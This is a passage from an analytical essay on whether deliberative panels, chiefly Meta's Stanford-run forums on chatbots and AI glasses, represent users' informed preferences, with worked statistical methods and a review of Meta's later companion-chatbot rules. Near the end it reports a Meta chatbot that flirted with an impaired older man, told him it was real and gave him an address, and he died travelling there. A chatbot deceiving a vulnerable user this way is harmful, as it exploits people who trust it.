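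The age gaps were at least as large. Americans under 45 were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older members to romance, any legal use, and chatbots that help with human relationships. These gaps were among those that persisted most through deliberation. In Spain, a new gap opened because 18- to 24-year-olds withdrew support for romance while everyone older became more supportive. Germans aged 18 to 24 moved further from older members on offensive and humanlike chatbots.

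Younger people use chatbots more, so part of the gap between users' and non-users' ratings may be due to age. Chang and colleagues report ratings by age and by use separately. A table combining the two would show how much of the gap remains among people of the same age.

### Why the gaps narrowed

The gap between users and non-users can narrow without anyone changing their mind if non-users who try a chatbot are then counted as users. In the United States, the share of members who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% over the course of the forum, presumably because many people tried one out of curiosity. In the illustrative panel, support was 55% among users and 30% among non-users. If 12 of every 40 non-users try a chatbot and keep their opinions, and their support is also 30%, support among "users" falls to 51% and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 21. If the people who tried one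 were already the most supportive non-users, the gap would grow. In their account of the gaps, Chang and colleagues do not specify whether members stayed in the group they started in. Any reanalysis should group members by the answers they gave before the event.

If the narrowing was real, the most favorable explanation is that people learned. The share of Americans who knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is (a confident falsehood) rose from 34% to 50%, and the share who could identify how chatbots work rose from 30% to 37%. Non-users probably had more to learn, so if learning explains the narrowing, they should have moved further than users. The narrowing did come largely from non-users in Brazil, and also in Spain on the use of past conversations.

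A less flattering possibility is that users gave way to non-users who had nothing to lose. The panel averages help to test this. On free use including romance, the American average rose from 4.40 to 4.55. If the groups moved towards each other and users' average fell by $x$ points, non-users' average must have risen by

$$\frac{0.15 + 0.595\,x}{0.405} \approx 0.37 + 1.47\,x.$$

A fall of 0.2 among users would mean a rise of about 0.66 among non-users. On this proposal, then, non-users gave more ground.

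By contrast, the American average for the proposal to allow any legal use, whether or not users are informed, fell from 5.35 to 5.02. If users were again the more favourable group and non-users moved up towards them by 0.2, users must have come down by about 0.7. They may have yielded to non-users' discomfort, or they may have accepted a good argument about people who don't know what they are dealing with, since this proposal dropped the condition that users be informed. The drop in the American average was also not significantly larger than the control group's.

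Social pressure is harder to test from averages. Members fill in the final survey privately, which should weaken the pressure, though people may keep a view that they adopted to get along with nine others. The organisers can use data they already have to test whether a group's make-up affected its members' views. In randomly assigned groups of ten from a panel with 60% users, about 17% of groups will contain four users or fewer, and another 17% will contain eight or more. If users in the first kind of group moved further towards non-users' views than users in the second, the mix of people in their group changed their minds. A second survey some months later would help to tell persuasion from pressure, because a view that someone adopted only to be agreeable should fade after the group disbands.

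Learning seems the most likely explanation for non-users' greater openness to romance, given whose views changed. For the other gaps, the published figures don't support one explanation over another.

### Results by use since 2023

Chang and colleagues report that the 2024 forum on AI agents had 1,033 people in its control groups. The panel members rated nineteen proposals and preferred agents that ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They also wanted to actively choose whether an agent remembers them, instead of having memory on by default.

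Stanford CDDRL's summary reports that large majorities had used AI before the event, and that in Turkey the share rose from nearly 70% to 84% afterwards. It also reports that gender made no consistent difference to the ratings. It does not break the ratings down by AI use, so it is unclear whether the preference for active choice came from people who use these agents or from people imagining them.

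The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's and Meta's summaries of the November 2025 forum on AI agents, in *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, also report findings for participants as a whole.

The omission is clearest in the detailed American report on the wearables forum of the same month. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked members how many hours a day they used AI, and 57.9% said they spent none on it for work or school. The report breaks down the ratings by gender, age, education and whether members live in a city, a suburb or the country. It doesn't break them down by AI use, the comparison that matters most to users, although the lab had collected the data to do so.

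Outside researchers may fill the gap. Meta is supporting a consortium of independent researchers to analyse the forums' data, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, compares members by traits such as age, gender, education and income. Its abstract doesn't list chatbot use among these traits, though adding it would take very little work.

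### Reweighting the panel to match the user base

Once results by use exist, the simplest correction is to give each kind of member the weight that their kind has among users:

$$\hat S_{\text{users}} = \sum_g w_g S_g,$$

where $S_g$ is support in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of all users. For the invented panel, non-users get a weight of zero and support becomes 55%. The same ratings can also estimate the public's view. The survey organisation NORC found that 51% of Americans do not use AI at all for personal activities. With that weight on non-users, support is 42%. One set of answers therefore gives 42%, 45% or 55%, depending on whom the panel is supposed to represent.

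The weights can also reflect how much people use the product. NORC found that 14% of Americans use AI daily for personal activities, which is about 29% of those who use it that way at all. Suppose 240 of the panel's 400 members are users, but only 24 of them are daily users. Suppose also that 80% of the daily users favour the rule, compared with 52% of the other users. Weighting daily users up from 10% to 29% of all users raises users' support from 55% to about 60%. But the 80% comes from 24 people and has a margin of error of about 16 points, and the reweighted group of 240 is only as precise as an unweighted group of about 170.

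Reweighting can prove that the mix of members decided the result. In the 2023 American data, the mix probably decided the result on chatbot romance, even after deliberation. The panel's final average was 4.55, so users' final average was above the midpoint unless the gap had shrunk to about 1.1 points. Chang and colleagues describe the narrowing as slight.

Reweighting cannot undo the effects of the discussions. If non-users talked users out of a preference, the reweighted results will reflect the preference that users ended up with.

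### Comparing changes with the control group

Comparison with the control group shows whether deliberation changed opinion at all. In 2023, the panel's change differed significantly from the control group's on seven of 36 proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two in each country. An effect smaller than about half a point would usually have gone undetected in the American samples, so there may have been other effects. Still, on most proposals, a survey of the same people without the weekend of deliberation would have given nearly the same averages.

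In the American panel, deliberation had its largest effect on ratings of letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user. The panel's rating fell by 0.97 points and the control group's by 0.37, so the effect of deliberation was a drop of 0.60 points.

A significant result can still mislead if the two groups start at different levels. In Germany, support for letting informed users do as they like, including romance, rose by 0.53 on the panel and fell by 0.07 in the control group, an estimated effect of 0.60. But the German panel started about a point below the control group, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low first readings to be followed by more typical ones.

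A better way to measure the effect on users is to subtract the change among users in the control group from the change among users on the panel. This would need no new data, because the control group filled in the same surveys. If Americans in the control group used chatbots at the same rate as the panel, the group would include about 140 users, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

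Such a result could show that deliberation changed what users wanted. Whether the change brought them closer to an informed preference depends on what they learned. The share of Americans at the wearables forum who knew what kind of data language models use barely rose, from 12.0% to 13.4%. Participants learned definitions much better than how the systems work, and a preference about data sharing based on so little knowledge of data is only partly informed.

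### Estimating informed preferences from a survey

Political scientists developed a way to estimate informed preferences without bringing people together, so they could study how elections and polls would change if citizens knew more. Larry Bartels applied it in 1996 to six American presidential elections and estimated that incumbents did about five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus extended it to opinions on policy in 1998.

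The researcher surveys a large number of people about their opinions, their traits and what they know. A statistical model then estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among people with the same traits:

$$\Pr(\text{favour}_i) = F\left(\alpha + \beta K_i + \gamma' X_i + \delta' K_i X_i\right).$$

Here $K_i$ is person $i$'s score on the knowledge questions, $X_i$ stands for traits such as age and education, and $F$ turns the total into a probability. The last term lets knowledge matter more for some people than for others. To estimate informed opinion, the researcher sets everyone's $K$ to the top score, keeps their traits the same, and averages the predictions.

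Suppose a company surveys 1,000 users about a default setting that keeps their conversations for training, and asks whether they know how it works.

| | Informed | In favour | Uninformed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 300 | 60% | 100 | 70% |
| 35 and over | 100 | 20% | 500 | 50% |

Actual support is 52%. Support among informed users is 50%, which suggests that information hardly matters. But three-quarters of the informed users are young, and young users like the setting. If all 400 younger users had the opinions of informed younger users, and all 600 older users those of informed older users, support would be

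$$0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 36\%.$$

A majority in favour has become a clear majority against.

The method is cheap, it studies actual users, and participants cannot pressure one another. Its weakness is that it assumes informed and uninformed people of the same age and education differ only in what they know. The 100 informed older users may have looked up the setting because they were already suspicious of the company, in which case telling the other 500 about it would not make them suspicious too. The estimate for older users, who make up 60% of all users, depends on those 100 people.

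The choice of knowledge questions also matters. Martin Gilens showed in 2001 that specific facts, such as the direction of the crime rate or the small share of the American budget spent on foreign aid, change opinions in ways that general political knowledge does not predict. Similarly, someone who can define a hallucination may not know that talking to a warm chatbot for a month can increase attachment. Gilens also used a more convincing design, giving a fact to a random half of respondents and comparing them with the rest. An AI company could quickly run such an experiment with its users. The result would show how that one fact affects opinion, but not what users would think after hearing and debating everything relevant.

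The survey estimate and the panel have different weaknesses, so running both is useful. If the reweighted panel results and the survey estimate both indicate that informed users oppose a setting, the assessor would be misled only if both were wrong for unrelated reasons.

### Repeating the panel

A single panel's answer can't show whether another panel would answer the same question the same way. Running several panels in parallel, with separate samples and the same materials, would test this directly.

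If four panels of 100 users finished with 48%, 55%, 61% and 68% in favour of a proposal, the average would be 58%. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.9 points between panels, but the observed standard deviation is 8.5. The excess suggests that something in the process, perhaps a forceful expert or a few talkative members, adds variation with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The margin of error for any one panel is then about 17 points, not the 10 that its sample size implies.

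The company-backed forums are not parallel panels in this sense, because the countries, years and subjects differ. In these forums, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has asked ten national panels since 2023 whether AI has a positive impact on their lives. Agreement rose during deliberation in all ten, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 points in Turkey. Support for the claim that people will feel less lonely with chatbots also rose during deliberation in all four countries in 2023, though barely in Brazil, but support for a similar claim about AI fell in the 2024 forum.

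The result on AI's impact was consistent across all ten events, but this shows only that the process is reliable. The events had the same organiser and format and the same company among their backers, so any slant in how they present AI would also produce a rise every time. Informed people might equally tend to be enthusiastic about AI.

To separate the effects of a panel's briefing and its membership, an organiser has to change one at a time. One panel could use a briefing written by critics of the company. Another could consist only of users, with the same materials and experts as a mixed panel. If 60% of the users-only panel ended up supporting a proposal, compared with 48% of users on the mixed panel, the presence of non-users would be the likely reason. That comparison would show whether users give way to non-users, which reanalysing a mixed panel cannot fully do. It would still be unclear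 which result was better informed, because non-users may have raised something true that users prefer not to think about.

### When voters decide on an assembly's proposal

Governments have sometimes put an assembly's proposal to a referendum. This seems like the ideal check, because the people the assembly was meant to represent vote on the proposal themselves.

| Vote | Proposal | Members' verdict | Voters in favour |
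|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | Single transferable vote for provincial elections | 146 to 7 in favour | 57.7% |
| British Columbia, 2009 | The same system again | No new assembly | 39.1% |
| Ontario, 2007 | Mixed-member proportional voting | 94 to 8 in favour | 36.9% |
| Ireland, 2015 | Same-sex marriage | 79% in favour | 62.1% |
| Ireland, 2015 | Lower minimum age for presidents | Narrowly in favour | 26.9% |
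| Ireland, 2018 | Removing the constitutional ban on abortion | 87% against keeping it in full | 66.4% |

Politicians held a third of the seats in the Irish convention that considered marriage and the minimum age for presidential candidates. The later assembly on abortion consisted of ordinary citizens and an appointed chair. Caragiannis and colleagues cite it as a case where an assembly led to a referendum and then a change in the law.

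Referendum results don't show that the Irish assembly on abortion served the public and the Canadian ones did not. In 2005 a clear majority of British Columbia's voters backed their assembly's proposal, which failed only because the government required 60%. Four years later most voters rejected the same system. The assembly's work was the same at both votes, but the campaign, the political mood and how much people remembered about the assembly had changed.

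The Canadian assemblies' members had also spent months studying voting systems, which most voters had not. The large gap between the members' recommendations and the result of the vote could mean that learning changed the members' minds, but they may also have simply become enthusiasts for a complicated system.

Voters' approval of an assembly's proposal isn't decisive either, because they can endorse a proposal that is bad for them or one they would have liked without any assembly. For example, Irish opinion had been moving towards same-sex marriage for years before the constitutional convention met.

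Sometimes a referendum puts a different proposal to voters than the one an assembly recommended. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care, after a citizens' assembly on gender equality had called for changes to the same parts of the constitution. The government had written its own wording, and its care amendment was weaker than what the assembly had asked for. Some people who voted no may therefore have agreed with the assembly.

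A rejection is still evidence that something went wrong, if only in how the assembly explained itself. An AI company could apply Pitkin's test of serious and persistent conflict by asking two random samples of its users whether they approve of a panel's recommendation, after having one sample read the panel's reasons and the best case against them. Suppose 58% of the users who read the arguments approve, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Then much of the opposition came from not having heard the arguments. If approval is about 40% in both samples, the panel has probably recommended something users don't want even when they understand it.

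## Checking whether panel members reasoned on users' behalf

When a panel recommends what informed users want, its members may have thought carefully about users, or they may have followed their own tastes and happened to reach the same answer. An assessor cannot tell which from the ratings alone. The difference matters for the company's next question, because a panel that was right by coincidence will probably make the wrong recommendation once its members and the users want different things.

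Ballangé (2024) argues in *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?* that trusting a panel because its members were chosen at random is blind trust, and that people should judge a panel by the quality and openness of its justifications.

### How members see their role

The most useful figures come from the French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–2020. The government asked 150 randomly selected people to work out how France could cut its emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Thirty social scientists observed the sessions and surveyed the members. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports how 116 members described their role in the first session.

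| Members said they would speak for | Share |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 36% |
| Themselves and people like them | 22% |
| Particular causes | 21% |
| The broader public | 19% |
| Other groups and special interests | 3% |

Only about 22 of the convention's 159 official participants said they saw themselves as speaking for the public, and 43 did not answer. Even if all 43 had chosen the public, the share would have been about 65 in 159, or 41%.

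The survey recorded one role per person, though someone can easily have two. It took place on the opening weekend, and members may have changed how they saw their role over the next eight months. Giraudet and colleagues give no later figures for this question, and only about 65 members answered their final-session survey. Some members did think in Pitkin's terms. One young member told the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who observed the convention, that representing the young meant "being their loudspeaker, acting for them".

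The members' actions mostly fit the survey. The public sent in about 3,400 contributions through a website, but the convention made little use of them. Members also voted, by majorities of 60% to 80%, against putting their technical proposals to a referendum. A common argument was that voters would be less "enlightened" than the members had become. Other members expected people to vote for or against President Macron instead of the proposals, or dreaded having to campaign. Members did worry about their credibility with the public, especially when they debated a shorter working week and lower speed limits, but that is different from looking after the public's interests.

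Members of the convention mostly spoke for themselves or for causes, but *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (Fabre, Apouey et al., 2021) found majority support for all but one of their proposed measures. It also found a widespread belief that the convention was unrepresentative. *La Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (Courant, 2020) follows Pitkin in separating a panel's representativeness from "active representation", and the convention seems to have done better on representativeness.

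Whether panel members speak for themselves or for users matters on an AI panel where many members don't use the product, because non-users who speak for themselves aren't speaking for users. The distinction may well matter little on climate policy, which affects everyone. If 150 members resemble the public closely enough, their own views will add up to roughly what the public wants.

Asking members about their role would take an organiser almost no extra work. DemocracyNext's *Sample Assembly Member questionnaire for Evaluation*, which comes from guidelines the OECD published in 2021, already marks some questions for use at both the start and the end of an assembly. It recommends keeping the exact wording so that results are comparable, so an organiser should add a role question without changing the others. For an AI panel, the possible answers should include "people who use this product".

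### Coding the discussions

Transcripts are better evidence of how a member reasoned than her answers on a form, because she can write that she speaks for everyone and then spend the session talking about her own phone. To turn the transcripts into numbers, the assessor splits them into reasons, each a single claim for or against a proposal, and answers the same questions about every reason.

1. Whose interest does the speaker name? It could be the speaker's own, or that of people like the speaker, users in general, a particular group of users, bystanders, society or nobody.
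2. Does the speaker consider users who are absent? The coder records whether the speaker ignores them, mentions them in passing, or relies on something specific about their situation or wishes.
3. If the speaker favours something that users would dislike, does the speaker admit it and explain it? The explanation may appeal to users' own interest or to somebody else's.

The last question applies Pitkin's requirement that representatives who override people's wishes should be able to explain why in terms of those people's interest. The statements in the table are invented and concern a proposal that AI glasses (glasses with a camera and an AI assistant) should always show a light while recording.

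| Invented statement | Interest named | Absent users | Departure from users' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd never buy a pair, and I don't want strangers filming me on the bus. Put a light on it." | The speaker's own, as a bystander | Ignored | Yes, with no admission or explanation |
| "My sister is nearly blind and wears hers all day. A light would make people stare at her, so I'm against it." | A particular group of users | Specific | None |
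| "People who own these will hate the light. I'd still keep it, because otherwise cafés will just ban the glasses." | Users in general | Specific | Yes, with an explanation in terms of users' own interest |

The codes describe the reasons and don't grade them. The bus passenger has a good point, and the rule may need to protect people in that position. A deaf member who says live captions would change her life is speaking only for herself, but she is telling the others something about users that they could hardly have worked out alone. The assessor should therefore also record whether each speaker uses the product. A discussion in which users talk about themselves and non-users respond to what they say could serve users well.

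Two people should code the same sample separately, without knowing how the members finally voted. Imagine that they code 200 reasons for whether the speaker considers absent users at all. Each answers yes for 40 of them, and they agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. That sounds good, but two coders who each said yes to a random fifth would agree 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

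$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.53.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coders' kappa is 0.53. Each marked 40 reasons yes, but only 25 of those were the same. They should sharpen the definitions and try again before anyone reports a percentage. Once the definitions work, a language model could code the remaining transcripts cheaply, with people checking a random sample.

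A more basic weakness of coding is that people can present their own preferences as concern for others. A member who finds AI glasses creepy may say they are bad for the people who wear them. One partial test is whether the stated reasons predict the private ratings. If members who talked about disabled users then rated automatic recording no higher than other members with the same starting opinion, the talk probably made little difference to them.

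### The wearables forum

The November 2025 forum on AI glasses is a good case for this check because the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's June 2026 report on the forum's 319 American members includes quotations from the discussions as well as the ratings. The last two columns of the table leave out members who answered "don't know" or gave no answer.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Before, among those with an opinion | After, among those with an opinion |
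|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer controls when the glasses process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 80.6% | 87.2% |
| The glasses choose what to capture but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 48.1% |
| The glasses capture on their own | 18.2% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 16.6% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% | 67.2% | 81.8% |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 39.0% | 24.4% |

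Leaving out the undecided removes about half of the 13-point rise in support for user control, but most of the rise in support for workplace and school rules remains. The report compares the control group with the panel only at the start, so it does not estimate how much of either rise came from deliberating.

The proposal "I think I should control when AI is processing my environment" is about what members want for themselves, so someone could agree with it without having thought about any other user. Strong support for it therefore doesn't show that members reasoned on users' behalf, even though it looks like a result that a panel acting for users would produce.

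It is also unclear how many members were users or expected to become users. After the forum, 35.8% thought AI glasses would help them do what they want in daily life, and 57.9% of members spent no time on AI tools for work or school. Many members will probably encounter AI glasses mainly when other people wear them.

That affects how to read their concern for bystanders, which came up throughout the discussions. Members objected that constant capture would disrespect "other people that may not want to be captured", and many thought that even at home a wearer should get consent before recording others. This concern may have been public-spirited, but someone who will never own a pair can only be a bystander, so protecting bystanders' privacy also protects her own.

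The proposals on capture also included none specifically about protecting bystanders. Members who wanted to protect them could oppose automatic capture and support control by the wearer, but a wearer with full control of the camera can still film a stranger.

Members' comments about disability are the clearest sign that they reasoned on users' behalf. They suggested that glasses that work without asking permission each time could read text aloud to people with poor sight or help those who are hard of hearing. Under the coding scheme, this names a particular group of users and relies on something specific about their situation. It also conflicts with the rule most members preferred, which makes it less likely that they were rationalising. The published profile of the members leaves out disability, so it's unclear whether disabled members raised the point or others raised it on disabled users'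 behalf. None of the proposals on capture offered an exception that members could vote for.

Support for workplace and school rules is harder to count as reasoning on users' behalf. The main reasons were that students might cheat and that the glasses threatened privacy and data security at work. These concerns are reasonable, but they belong largely to schools, colleagues and employers. A worker who relies on the glasses could lose them under such a rule, and the report records no explanation from members to someone in that position. The panel also included no pupils under 18.

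The ratings also don't show how far members meant to override users. While 80.4% wanted workplaces and schools to decide, 49.4% wanted people to decide for themselves in those places. These figures add up to 129.8%, so at least 29.8% of members supported both. They may have thought an employer should decide whether staff may wear the glasses and each wearer should decide what to record, or they may simply have found both ideas appealing.

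Members' knowledge limited what they could do for users. Only 13.4% knew what kind of data language models use, and only 60.3% could pick out an accurate description of AI wearables after the forum, up from 46.1%. People can decide that a camera should get permission before recording without understanding training data, but they need that kind of knowledge to judge whether a data-sharing setting is good for others.

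About 64 members (20%) agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, though more than 90% said it gave everyone the opportunity to take part. The software prompts people to speak and to weigh both sides, and some members may have mistaken these prompts for attempts to influence the group. The lab could check whether the 64 came from a few groups and whether those groups' opinions shifted more than other groups' opinions. It could also use its transcripts to count how often members gave reasons like the one about disability, since a handful of quotations can't show how common such reasons were.

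### Design choices that affect reasoning

An organiser can make it easier or harder for members to think about users. Who writes the options probably has the widest effect, because a concern that matches no proposal doesn't show up in the ratings. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, has the same limitation. Under it, a council of 100 representative Americans would select constitutions for AI systems (documents that set out how a system should behave) from a pool that includes the leading labs' own, but would not draft them.

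*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes citizens' assemblies in which members can ask to hear particular experts and then write their own recommendations. The French convention did this, with mixed results. A governance committee framed the topics so that nuclear power hardly came up. Members removed the carbon tax from the agenda after a few of them angrily interrupted a session on it, even though 72 of 136 had supported raising the tax when the researchers first asked. Each member helped draft only about a fifth of the measures. Members then voted on the measures in 44 blocks and approved 43, partly because nobody could reject one measure without rejecting its whole block.

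Writing proposals also takes months, and ratings of a fixed list are easier to compare before and after deliberation. A deliberative poll could keep its list and let the small groups add a few proposals for everyone to rate at the end. The added proposals would have no initial ratings for comparison, but that seems a minor drawback if they show what the list left out.

An explicit instruction would take even less work. The organiser could ask members to rate each proposal by how good it would be for people who use the glasses, whether or not the members would use them. Members might guess badly, or take the instruction as permission to decide what is good for strangers. They might also stop mentioning their own experience or overlook bystanders. Asking for two ratings, one for themselves and one for users, would keep the two judgements separate.

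An experiment could show whether the instruction changes how people reason. A forum the size of the American one has about 32 groups of ten, and the organiser could give the instruction to a random 16. Suppose that coders examine 30 reasons from each group, and that 20% of reasons name users' interests without the instruction and 35% with it. Members of a group influence one another, so if the correlation between reasons from the same group is 0.05, the 480 reasons on each side carry as much information as

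$$\frac{480}{1 + 29 \times 0.05} \approx 196$$

independent ones. The margin of error on the difference is then about 9 points, so a gap of 15 would be convincing. It would still be possible that the instruction had changed only the members' vocabulary, so the organiser should compare the ratings too.

**Reserving places for heavy users** would let other members check their guesses against someone's experience. A blind member who wears AI glasses could quickly say whether permission requests are a nuisance. But heavy users may defend a habit, and in the British trial of AI companions nearly a quarter of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Other members may also defer to heavy users. Including some people who used the product heavily and gave it up would help.

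A panel can either include minors as members or appoint an advocate to speak for them. The French convention admitted 16- and 17-year-olds, who made up about five of its 159 participants. One 17-year-old found it "a little arrogant" to claim to represent the young but was trying to. Five teenagers cannot speak for every child, and a nine-year-old could not follow the sessions. An advocate such as a youth worker can prepare a case and argue it against confident adults. But people whose job is to protect children may give too little weight to what children enjoy, so the advocate should have to report children's wishes separately from the advocate's own view of what is good for them.

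**Reporting back to users** would do the most to meet Pitkin's demand for responsiveness. Members who know users will read their reasons have to find reasons users could accept, and users can point out mistakes. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) mentions a 2024 German panel on disinformation whose members worked with input from thousands of people online, so the French failure to use public contributions wasn't inevitable. But the French members were already overwhelmed with information, and an open website attracts the people who care most. A company could instead send the panel's draft reasons to a random sample of users and give members a summary of the replies before they finish.

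Members may also need protection from outside pressure, which is why the French organisers made the drafting confidential from the sixth session onwards. The organisers later brought members back to grade the government's response, and they gave its follow-up an average of 3.3 out of 10. This grading held the government accountable to the panel but did not make members accountable to the public.

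### Independence from the sponsor

The sponsor influences all of these choices, and several writers in 2026 argued that it should not control panels. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of the leading AI labs and national governments.

Landemore and Tang start from an agreement in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI development should slow down and promised outside evaluators access to their systems. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but players stop cooperating if they expect others to defect. Each lab or country would prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead if it could be sure that its rivals were slowing down too. That assurance requires verification and a witness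 whom all sides believe. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the labs engage them and set the thresholds they use.

A critic likewise has little reason to accept a favourable result from a company's user panel if the company picks the question, pays for the event and owns the product. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) extends this worry to universities, which the industry increasingly funds, and favours having civil society write the rules. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with a civil-society secretariat, was developing a toolkit for community assemblies.

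Independence also has drawbacks. An outside organiser may have no access to the company's user data, and the company may feel free to ignore advice it didn't ask for. Civil-society groups have agendas too. Most members of the wearables forum did not think AI glasses would be useful, even though Meta sells them, so the forum doesn't seem to have been an exercise in flattery. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, sets a minimum standard of being representative, transparent and accountable, and argues that companies themselves could act on it. A reasonable compromise is for the company to pay, and for an outside body to choose the proposals and experts and publish the transcripts.

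Landemore and Tang's assembly would also have a different constituency. It would speak for humanity on the pace of AI, so it could rightly recommend something that today's users dislike. The assembly's independence, but not its membership, is worth copying in a user panel.

### What members lose by learning to represent

Most of these changes would make members better informed and more used to thinking about other people. They would also make members less like the users they came from, which strengthens Lafont's objection that deliberation itself removes that likeness. Members are somewhat unusual from the start. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues note in *Fair Enough?* that people who join such panels tend to be more engaged than average. The council of 100 would increase the difference much further, because its members would be briefed for three months before a two-year term, using materials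 compiled by experts in government and industry.

The French members' remark about enlightened voters shows how reasoning on others' behalf can go wrong, because people who have learned a great deal may stop thinking they need to listen to others. But the public later backed nearly all their measures, so long study need not give members very different views from the public's.

An organiser can measure how far training members to deliberate for users moves a panel from users' current opinions, and whether it brings the panel closer to their informed opinions. Suppose that 40% of users support a rule at the start, and 60% support it after reading the arguments on both sides. A panel with the usual briefing ends at 50% support, and one whose members also had the training ends at 62%. The training has increased the panel's distance from users' current opinions from 10 points to 22, but reduced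 its distance from their informed opinions from 10 points to 2. That would be worthwhile. If users' support had stayed at 40% after reading, the training would only have moved the panel further from their opinions, and the organiser should suspect that it had taught members the trainers' opinions.

How similar panel members should remain to users depends on the question. Training members adds little when the question is whether a chatbot should be chatty or curt, because they mainly need to share users' tastes. It could help a great deal in judging whether an AI companion will leave people lonelier after a year, since members who are just like users will probably make the same mistakes about that.

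## Testing whether the recommendations benefit users

Careful reasoning about users can still produce a recommendation that wouldn't help them, and even a good recommendation does nothing if the company ignores it. An assessor therefore has to find out whether the company adopted the recommendation, whether its product then changed, and whether users were better off.

A favourable answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. If a nurse tells a hospital that a patient needs a different drug and the hospital does nothing, the nurse has acted in the patient's interest as far as she could, but the patient is no better. Similarly, a good recommendation that a company ignores may show that the panel tried to act for users, even though users gained nothing. It also counts against the claim that the panel and the company together act for users, because together they achieved nothing.

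Users can also benefit when a company makes a change that a panel recommended but does so for another reason, such as a lawsuit. The panel deserves credit only for uptake, meaning a change by the company that can be traced to the panel's recommendation.

### What the 2023 panels recommended on companionship

Meta's 2023 forum produced one of the clearest recommendations of any company-backed panel. Members rated the proposal that developers should train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romantic relationships. Chang and colleagues report these results on the 0 to 10 scale:

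| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before deliberation | 7.71 | 8.23 | 7.35 | 7.50 |
| Average after deliberation | 7.98 | 7.94 | 7.62 | 7.55 |
| In favour afterwards | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Opposed afterwards | 9.5% | 9.1% | 10.0% | 13.2% |

Only the German change was statistically significant, and it was a fall. Members mostly arrived with this view and kept it.

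The advice was less clear about how far a ban should go. In Brazil, 63.7% of members also favoured letting people interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law, so at least 42% supported both that and the friendship-only rule. The permissive proposal didn't mention romance, and some members probably didn't think of it. When a proposal did mention romance, only about 37% in each country supported it, even with the condition that users be informed. None of these proposals treated adults and teenagers differently.

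### Meta's companion rules after the forum

Meta published the results alongside the April 2024 Stanford report. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, by Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, lists the company's main takeaways, including that most members accepted humanlike chatbots as long as people are informed. The list omits the result on companionship. Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings because they "can help plan for future work", a statement that does not commit the company to any action.

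By then, Meta's staff had been arguing about romantic chatbots for months. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* describes internal messages obtained by New Mexico's attorney general, who sued Meta over harm to children. In January 2024, the head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. According to a summary of a February meeting, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use.

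Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing. Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. These decisions came after the panels had voted and before the public had seen the results. There is no public evidence that anyone in the discussions mentioned the forum.

The rules became public in August 2025. Horwitz (2025), in the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported that Meta's policies treated romantic overtures as a feature of products open to anyone aged 13 or over. Its internal standards for chatbots ran to more than 200 pages and classed romantic or sensual conversation with a child as acceptable. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (Dawn, 2025) reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering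 staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, Meta removed them and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It kept the provisions that allowed romantic role play with adults.

Meta's written rules allowed romance with adults nearly two years after about three-quarters of each panel had favoured friendship only. Until that month, the rules had also allowed romance with children.

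Horwitz's article is mainly about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose thinking a stroke had impaired. A Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie flirted with him, told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. The chat had opened with a notice that an AI generated the messages, and "AI" appeared under the character's name. That may count as informing the user, but it is hard to believe that members meant this when they accepted humanlike chatbots on the condition that users be informed. His death shows a kind of harm that an average could easily hide, though one case cannot show how romantic chatbots affect most users.

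Meta's announced changes since then have concerned teenagers:

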